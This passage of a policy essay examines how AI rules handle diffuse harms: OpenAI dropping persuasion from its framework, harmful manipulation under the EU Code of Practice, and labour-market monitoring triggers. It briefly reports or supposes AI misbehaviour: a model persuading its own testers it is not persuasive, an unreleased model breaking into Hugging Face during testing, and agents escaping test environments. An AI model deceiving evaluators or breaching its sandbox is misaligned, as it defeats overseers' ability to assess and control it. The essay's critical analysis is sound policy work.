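The replacements also cover different problems. Rules for a model's behaviour may reduce how often it manipulates people unprompted, and investigations can catch an organised campaign. But if millions of people gradually come to share a model's mistakes through ordinary conversations, no one has broken a usage policy and there is no campaign to investigate.

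### Why leave persuasion out?

A company that promises to hold back a product needs to know when the promise applies. If the test is vague, managers under commercial pressure can interpret the result to suit themselves, which makes the promise worthless. Managers who take the test seriously may instead hold back a useful model for no good reason. This is especially likely with persuasion because the same ability has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that does this well would also score high on a persuasion test.

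Mistakes about persuasion are also easier to correct. It is too late to withhold a model once an engineered epidemic has begun, but if a model turns out to be misleading voters, the developer can usually retrain it, close accounts or change the rules while the harm is still small. Withholding one developer's model also does little about persuasion by other models, whereas labelling laws and better-informed voters would help against all of them. OpenAI made this point when it wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

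An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI anonymously told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to leave malicious persuasion to the terms of service. He said the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical weapons attack.

This is a strong argument against a threshold that stops releases, at least with current tests, but a much weaker one against testing. OpenAI could have kept publishing the results without tying them to any decision, as it might have done under a Research Category, and this would have cost little compared with training a model.

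### When the harm protects itself

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for including persuasion in 2023. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (2025) accepts that harms people can deal with after they begin may not belong in such a framework, but he objects that persuasion could stop being one of those harms. A sufficiently persuasive model may also persuade the people who ought to correct the harm. It could even convince its testers that it is not especially persuasive. He thinks this problem would begin well below the old Critical level, and that no response by society could cope with a model that reached it.

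OpenAI could reply that such a model is hypothetical and that the company reviews its categories when it learns something significant. It could add that a model would have to persuade nearly everyone who could object, including rival companies, hostile governments and people who never use the model. That is much harder than persuading the person it is talking to.

The second reply is fairly convincing about a whole society, but less so about a small group of decision-makers. If a company's executives rely on the model for advice about whether to restrict it, the model only has to persuade them. The first reply depends on someone noticing the change in time, and OpenAI has given up the scores most likely to reveal it. Mowshowitz's argument shows why waiting for clear evidence is riskier here than with most slow harms, though not that self-protecting persuasion is likely.

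Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, was describing OpenAI's approach more than criticizing it when he spoke to Goldman and Kahn, though he is sometimes counted among the critics. He said that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power is "still a contested issue". OpenAI could cite that uncertainty as a reason not to set a threshold, but it is also a reason to keep collecting evidence.

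In the same article, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. A threshold based on average persuasiveness would also miss much of this danger, so her point supports separate protections for those groups at least as much as it supports restoring the old category.

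Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that companies were giving a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to it. The scores are mixed evidence for her concern. On the Reddit test, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all fell in the same 80–90% range, but o3-mini did far better than o1 at getting paid. By 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had reported the result stated in its title. Its dialogues differ from OpenAI's written arguments, but the result casts doubt on whether a new model would still score Medium on the grounds that top human persuaders are better.

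### Where the rules stand in late 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and because another, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes new safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security. These respond to sudden, measurable dangers, the kind version 2 was designed for, and give no sign that persuasion will return.

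When OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, its *Path to Astra* still linked to version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. The company's list of safety publications from 7 October to 9 November contains no replacement, so version 2, which does not include persuasion, appears to remain in force. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) names harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, but this conflicts with the text of version 2 and probably comes from the 2023 list.

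The behaviour rules have changed more. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A model that followed this value would manipulate people less, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

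Mowshowitz wrote in April 2025 that similar frameworks at other companies, like OpenAI's, left persuasion out. He traced the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to Meta, whose framework OpenAI cites as an influence. Google has since added persuasion to its framework. Anthropic, Meta and xAI can revise theirs just as freely, so his remark is a poor guide to their current rules.

Economic disruption raises the same problem, because OpenAI counts economic damage towards severity. If AI cost five million workers $50,000 a year each, their combined loss of $250 billion a year would meet the definition of severe harm, provided lost wages count as damage. But the losses would build up gradually, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or taxes, so the risk would probably fail the last criterion. A cyberattack that did the same damage in a week could qualify. OpenAI doesn't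 list economic disruption as a tracked or research category.

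## Harmful manipulation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes "harmful manipulation" one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't leave out persuasion the way OpenAI did in its own framework. The Code affects OpenAI too, which has set out how its safety work fits the Code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

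### From the Act to the Code

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

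Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a code of practice that does.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code is not legally binding, but companies can use it to show that they comply until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55 in some other way. According to the Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

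### What counts as harmful manipulation

The definition of harmful manipulation is in Appendix 1.4 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. It covers models that enable the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The usual method of testing works much better for a plan to mislead a finance minister, where access is the likely bottleneck, than for a plan to mislead a large population. The Code puts both plans under one heading and applies the same procedure to them.

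The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it does not define persuasion, which can be honest. Whether honest persuasion counts as harmful manipulation therefore depends largely on the word "distortion", which the Code also leaves undefined. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. But it isn't limited to conversation, so it would cover a government that used a model to write a million posts, which Google's threshold doesn't clearly cover.

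The Code mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. It sets no minimum number of people affected or amount of damage.

"Strategic" and "targeting" both suggest that someone has a plan. The planner could be a user, or perhaps the model itself, because the Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate as a source of risk. If millions of people gradually pick up a political slant that nobody intended, it is doubtful whether the definition applies.

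Article 5 of the Act separately bans harmful manipulative practices. The ban has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It also covers people who use AI systems, while Article 55 applies only to companies that provide the most capable models. A company could breach Article 55 by failing to assess the risk, even if nobody used its model to manipulate anyone.

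### Two ways to move 10,000 votes

A hypothetical national election with ten million voters illustrates what a signatory has to do. In one version, a political consultant uses a company's model to build a free voting-advice chatbot, with hidden instructions to favour one party. Half a million voters use it, and 2% of them switch to that party from its main rival. In the other version, nobody intends to influence the vote, but the company's ordinary assistant describes the same party slightly too favourably. Five million voters use the assistant, and 0.2% of them make the same switch. In both versions, 10,000 voters switch, which changes the gap between the two parties by 0.2 percentage points.

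Measure 2.2 requires the company to write risk scenarios, which describe how a risk could become actual harm. The company chooses an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail. It could write up both versions, though the definition's wording gives it more reason to include the one with the consultant.

Under Measure 3.3, the company then models the risk. The Code defines risk modelling as "specifying pathways" by which the risk might materialise, and notes that people often use the term interchangeably with threat modelling. In the consultant's pathway, he has to build the chatbot without the company noticing, attract half a million users and change their minds, and the change has to last until polling day. Attracting the users is probably the bottleneck. In the assistant's pathway, people ask about politics, the answers lean one way, and some votes change. All of this happens in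 normal use, and no step stands out as one that would usually fail.

The company must then evaluate the model using methods at least as good as the state of the art and testers as skilled as the people likely to misuse it. For the consultant, testers could give the model his instructions and measure its effect on volunteers, much as Google DeepMind did. For the assistant, they could ask it thousands of neutral questions about the parties and have people rate the answers for bias. Both tests are feasible, but the second measures a slant of perhaps a few points on a rating scale, and the company would still have to work out how many votes that slant changes.

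The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity but accepts a qualitative one, such as "moderate". This is reasonable when nobody has better numbers, but it lets a company complete the paperwork without working out the effect on the population.

Measure 4.1 is the hardest to apply to diffuse harms. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are capability thresholds, used here as part of a way to comply with the law. They suit the consultant's chatbot reasonably well, because a more persuasive model would win him more votes. But the assistant's damage depends mainly on how many people use it. If it had 50,000 users instead of five million, it would move about 100 votes with the same capabilities.

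A company may add other measures to its tiers, and the Code lists the number of users as a source of risk, so a careful company could include reach, though it doesn't have to. For risks outside the compulsory four, a company that finds tiers unsuitable may use other criteria instead. Companies don't have this option for manipulation, the compulsory risk for which they most need it.

If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. Once it releases the model, Measure 3.5 requires it to keep monitoring. The Code suggests gathering user feedback, studying usage records in ways that protect privacy, and watching social media for patterns of use. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. Usage records might reveal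 the consultant's instructions and how often people ask the assistant about the election, but not how those people vote.

### When does the incident begin?

Signatories must also report serious incidents. The time allowed for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
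| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then give the start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

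The table has no row for manipulation. The consultant's scheme might count as a breach of fundamental rights law. If it does, the company would have 15 days to report it after finding out, and could name a start date, a group of users and a set of instructions.

The company has almost nothing to report about the biased assistant. The slant may have come from training data collected years earlier, no single voter can show that they were misled, and there may never be a day on which the company "becomes aware" of anything. Under the Code, companies can report approximate dates and indirect causes, and they should include related patterns from their monitoring. But they report those patterns only as part of an incident, so a pattern alone doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. Even if someone noticed that voters had shifted, they would have to show that the model caused it, which is itself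 hard.

### What the taskforce has discussed

Companies that signed the Code discuss such problems in a Signatory Taskforce with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, the taskforce considered how to write realistic manipulation scenarios. Transluce, an AI research organisation, introduced a way to sort the scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to the influence. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* gives chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as examples of such contexts.

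Sorting scenarios this way suits diffuse harms better than starting from an attacker. The biased assistant belongs under chatbots whether or not anyone intended the bias, and testers can copy the conditions in which people would encounter it. But the sorting doesn't give a company a limit for how much influence is too much, and the taskforce expected further work on how to apply the methods.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the 17 July meeting, the AI Office explained how usage data could complement tests done before release. Such data could supply the missing figure for the biased assistant's reach.

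Participants in the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which companies might use to justify going further because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. Google's framework contains such a clause. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. That limit matters a good deal for persuasion, because if several leading models are about equally persuasive, each company could cite the others' models as justification.

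More recent guidance covers other subjects. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

### Why only four risks are compulsory

The other three compulsory risks are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents. The list omits economic disruption and harm to democracy that doesn't come from manipulation, such as the loss of independent newspapers.

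Companies must still consider these. The Code requires them to draw up a wider list of possible risks, using examples that include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They then decide which of these risks are systemic for their model, and describe how they decided in a report to the AI Office. A company has to analyse economic disruption like the other systemic risks only if it concludes that the disruption is one.

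The Code doesn't give a separate reason for each omission, but its criteria suggest some. It counts a risk as more systemic if it moves fast, or if a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. Engineered pathogens meet both criteria, while job losses spread over thousands of employers meet neither, although they may well be hard to reverse and may grow with a model's capabilities and reach. A larger obstacle is the Code's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A firm can replace some of its staff with a cheap model two years behind the best, and rules for the best models would do little to prevent that. There is also no agreed capability measure for economic disruption from which to build the required tiers.

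MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected to the short list, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology and the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy. The Center was criticising the third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The main point of dispute is that the Act's definition puts fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public safety, while the Code leaves companies to decide whether most risks to rights and society need assessing. This creates a conflict of interest, because companies benefit from finding that their products do not threaten democracy.

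In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to apply its duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A regulator short of experts can check four assessments more thoroughly than twenty. A long list of risks might also encourage companies to write a few vague paragraphs about each one.

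The critics are right that the Act's definition is broader than the list, though it covers only risks tied to advanced models, as the drafters say. Adding economic disruption to the four compulsory risks would subject it to the requirement for capability tiers, which suits it badly. It would be better to require companies to assess economic disruption but let them choose criteria other than tiers. For now, the outcome depends on whether the AI Office challenges a company that leaves such a risk out.

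### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) date the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list manipulation among the subjects.

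On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies file incident reports but that the Commission lacks an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. These were break-ins at other companies, with dates and victims, which is the kind of event the reporting system was designed for. The system is much less likely to detect a slow change in what voters believe.

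An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) makes the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include several civil society groups, two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the Commission to check those claims and, where necessary, move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission has started building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission had used its new powers over model providers to request information, but no fines or formal proceedings had been publicly reported.

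The critics of the short list have gained some influence over how the Act works in practice. On 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two co-chairs. Uuk reports that the forum is considering whether to advise on AI companions. Manipulation by a companion would probably develop over months of conversation and might never produce an incident to report.

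## The case for monitoring society and adapting the rules

The fourth response is for governments to track outcomes they care about, such as employment or confidence in elections, and change the rules when those outcomes get worse. The EU's rules, Google's threshold and OpenAI's criteria all start instead from what one model can do.

One reason to monitor society and adapt the rules is that the same model can do very different amounts of harm in different places. Software that can do most of a call-centre worker's job will cause more hardship where employers can dismiss people within a week than where notice periods are long and the state pays for retraining. Another reason is that withholding one developer's software would not save those jobs if call centres could buy a rival's. A test of the model is therefore a poor guide to harms that also depend on local policy and on what other developers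 sell.

This argument is weaker when one developer is well ahead of its rivals, since withholding its model would then delay the harm for everyone. It is also weaker against rules that bind all developers. But even a perfect test of every model would leave out the laws and institutions that help determine how much harm the models do.

### Risks without a culprit

In 2019, most people divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes incentives so that even sensible people make dangerous choices. Its example is the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking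 timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways may therefore have helped start the war even though the trains ran as intended.

They argue that in many such situations, changing one person's or company's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the avalanche.

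Incentives can also help cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Commentators had first blamed the vision system, but testing that system alone would not have revealed the problem.

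Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain where to look for such risks but not what to measure. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) offer some guidance on measurement in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which divides evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, a capability test checks how often a model makes false statements. A human interaction study checks whether people believe them. A systemic impact evaluation checks whether, for example, public trust in shared news sources has changed.

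Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions but become clear across a whole system. When they collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023, they found few at the human interaction or systemic layers. They want evaluators to use both, along with the capability layer. They admit that systemic effects are hard to assess because societies are complex and noisy, and they consider capability tests essential as an early indicator. Their framework therefore supports monitoring society as well as testing models.

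### How much is at stake?

People who favour monitoring disagree about how bad these harms could get. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock brings it down. In her accumulative scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and economic turmoil weaken trust and markets before a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, unrest spreads, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response.

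Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and replies that this complexity makes it more important to monitor for early warnings and critical thresholds. Her reply shows that monitoring would be valuable, but not that it would work, and she doesn't say where the thresholds lie or which signals would give warning. Officials who don't know where a tipping point is can instead set an alarm at a level of unemployment or distrust that would be bad enough in itself.

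*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that requires no attacker or sudden shock. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour has less reason to care what those citizens want. If AI replaces people in enough roles, humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own institutions, and might even go extinct.

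Their argument affects which indicators to monitor, because they expect the economy could look healthy by the usual measures while this was happening. GDP might grow quickly as more of the activity it counts served AI systems. Labour's share of US GDP, which they say has stayed at around 60% for over a century, would be a better warning sign. It would still be incomplete, since people can also get income and influence from owning shares or from government payments.

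In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AI resembles earlier technologies, then job losses, inequality and the decline of the free press matter much more than the catastrophes that safety researchers usually discuss. They call these risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary capitalism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with power cuts and failing markets might struggle to keep building data centres.

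If society can recover from a harm, a government can wait for good evidence before acting, but otherwise the government has to act on early and ambiguous signs and accept some false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote for policymakers, calls this an evidence dilemma because rules based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. One way to manage the dilemma is to decide in advance how much evidence will be enough to act.

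### Changing society instead of the model

Monitoring only helps if someone can act on the results. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines "adaptation" as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Society can make a harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or repair the damage. To protect an election, for example, platforms could check that accounts belong to real people, and photographers and editors could record where images come from. In an extreme case, the government could rerun the election.

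Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They want society to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked.

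Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar policy of resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They expect some measures, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, to help however AI develops. They also support open models and more competition between developers, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Open models also make monitoring harder in one respect, because a developer can usually observe how people use a model on its own servers, but not how they use a copy they run themselves.

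### A trigger for customer-service jobs

To turn this cycle into a rule, officials have to choose an indicator, set a baseline, decide which reading will trigger which response, say who must act, and set a date to review the scheme. Suppose a US state is worried that AI will replace customer-service workers. With invented numbers, its scheme might look like this:

| Part of the scheme | The state's choice |
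|---|---|
| Indicator | Customer-service workers' share of new unemployment claims each quarter |
| Baseline | 4%, the average over the past five years |
| Trigger | A share above 5% for two quarters in a row |
| Response | 13 extra weeks of benefit, and free retraining, for these workers |
| Who acts | The labour department, within 30 days, using money the legislature has already set aside |
| Review | After two years |

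The state uses a share because a general recession would raise claims in every occupation, but would raise customer-service workers' share only if it hit them harder than others. If there are 400,000 new claims a quarter, the baseline is 16,000 from customer-service workers and the trigger is 20,000. If half of those 20,000 workers used all 13 extra weeks at $400 a week, the extra benefits would cost $52 million, which the legislature would need to plan for.

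The trigger has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the quarterly share normally varies around 4% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. About one reading in 160 will exceed 5% by chance. A state that watched 20 occupations for two years would take 160 readings, so a rule that required only one high quarter would produce about one false alarm. Requiring two high quarters in a row makes false alarms rarer.

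But if AI raises the share steadily by 0.1 points a quarter, the state will not respond for three years. By then there will have been 31,200 extra claims. With a trigger of one quarter above 4.5%, the state would respond after 18 months and 8,400 extra claims, but it would also get about 17 false alarms across the 20 occupations in two years. That might be acceptable if a false alarm only means paying for some unnecessary retraining.

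The state can extend unemployment benefits without knowing why people lost their jobs. Longer benefits help a worker whose employer moved the call centre abroad as much as one whose employer bought an AI system. If the state taxed AI companies instead, it would have to show that AI was responsible for the job losses.

The indicator can also miss people who are never hired. When a call centre stops hiring, the school leavers it would have taken on usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because they haven't worked. California's AI-Unemployment Tracker would probably miss them too, because it uses unemployment insurance claims (Mondaq, *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations*, 2026).

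### What medicines, banks and platforms suggest

Drug regulators have long monitored products after approval. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998. In July 1999, after 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, health officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer soon withdrew it. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market much longer. Merck began selling it in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by 2004. That year, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it.

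The difference is probably due partly to the kind of harm. A rare bowel obstruction soon after a vaccination is easy to notice, whereas heart attacks are common and a doctor can easily attribute one to age or smoking. Most diffuse AI harms are like the heart attacks. Reports of individual incidents are unlikely to reveal a small rise in something that already happens often, so regulators also need comparisons between groups.

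Banking rules come closest to having a stated trigger. Under the international Basel III standards, regulators can make banks hold a buffer of extra capital when lending grows too fast. The suggested size of the buffer depends on how far a country's ratio of private credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. It starts when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and rises to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Regulators can release the buffer in a crisis. The Bank of England did so in March 2020, cutting it from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The US Federal Reserve had no buffer to release because it had never raised its own above zero.

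However, the formula alone would have left Britain without a buffer too. The credit boom before 2008 had raised the long-run trend so much that lending looked low against it for years afterwards, and the Bank of England built the buffer on its own judgement. A labour department's baseline could mislead it in the same way if it came from years in which AI had already changed hiring. This is a good reason to review baselines regularly and to let officials act before the trigger is reached.

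The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, and to pay for independent audits. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later committed to withdrawing them from the EU permanently.

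The Act worked less well that winter in Romania. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the presidential election after intelligence reports alleged a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Eleven days later, the Commission opened proceedings about election risks on the platform. Whether the campaign changed the result is disputed, but the assessments and audits had not led anyone to fix the problem before the vote. TikTok Lite, which had one owner and a launch date, was much easier to act on.

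### Laws on AI and layoffs

New laws on AI and employment mostly create an indicator and leave the response for later. In March 2025, New York became the first state to require employers giving notice of a mass layoff to say whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason and, if so, to name the technology (TheWrap, *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*). By June 2025, no company had given AI as a reason, Shibu (2025) reported in *Is AI the Reason for Your Layoff?*.

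AI may have caused few mass layoffs by then, but companies may also be reluctant to name AI as a cause on a government form and readier to mention it elsewhere. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a private tracker that had recorded 267 layoff events by 1 July 2026. AI or automation was explicitly cited as a contributing cause in 56% of them. The two counts cover different periods and employers, so the difference between them doesn't show that anyone misreported. Still, a company can impress investors by saying that AI lets it manage with fewer staff, and it gains nothing by telling the labour department.

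California has gone further with Senate Bill 951, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the law is narrower than the original bill. The table compares the two versions, based on National Law Review's *California Legislature Proposes 90-Day Layoff Notice Requirement Due to Employer's AI Use* for the original and its *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions* for the final law.

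| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days | 60 days, as for other mass layoffs |
| Layoffs covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | Generally 50 or more workers within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 |
| Role of AI or automation | Sole or primary cause | Sole or substantial cause |
| Decisions to stop hiring | Employers must notify the state | No duty to notify |

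The notice must give the number, occupations and location of the jobs lost, the work that the employer will automate, and the type of technology. California will publish a summary every quarter. Its employment department must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, and may then recommend requiring notices when employers decide to stop hiring. The state will have an indicator, an agency in charge of it and something like a review date, but no threshold that triggers a response. The indicator will also miss employers that replace people gradually without a mass layoff. Mondaq's *California's New AI Disclosure Rules For Employers And Litigators* notes that the penalties are the same as for other layoff notices.

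New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. Companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, would have to estimate each year how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, whose hours had changed, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. A company that didn't report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on 22 July. In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required warnings that chatbots may be inaccurate (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She objected that it was inflexible and might restrict free speech. The free-speech objection seems less relevant to employment reports, so the veto is weak evidence of how she will decide on the labor bill.

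Senators have introduced two federal bills to collect data on AI and work, which differ mainly in whether companies would have to provide it. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Maruccia describes in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal*, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter. The Workforce Transparency Act would let companies choose whether to share data about how people use AI at work. Agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" if a company declined, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Senators were still pressing for better data in late July 2026, Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

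### After the warning

Even if all this reporting works, the harm may already be hard to undo by the time the indicator rises. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption of the labour market could lead to instability that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and companies may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. There would then be fewer trained people to return to those jobs if a government later wanted to reverse course.

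A scheme can reduce this problem with graduated triggers. In the customer-service example, the state could survey employers when the share passes 4.5% and pay for retraining only when it passes 5%. The survey is cheap, so false alarms matter less. But graduated triggers don't help if the harm weakens the institutions that are supposed to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence politics, which might include lobbying against the retraining. A legislature can make the response harder to block by passing it into law early, although a later legislature could repeal it.

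Another difficulty is that companies have much of the data. Developers can see which tasks people give their models, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, but governments usually see only what companies report. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Workforce Transparency Act, which would collect data on tasks and locations, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. If participation is voluntary, though, companies with the worst results may stay out. The participants may also change from year to year, which would make any baseline unreliable.

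Governments can get around part of this problem by surveying households and employers. Nine senators urged federal agencies to add questions about AI to the national surveys of both groups, in a letter reproduced in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* (Hampton Roads Messenger). Governments would learn little from such surveys about what people do with a particular model, but they wouldn't need its developer's cooperation.

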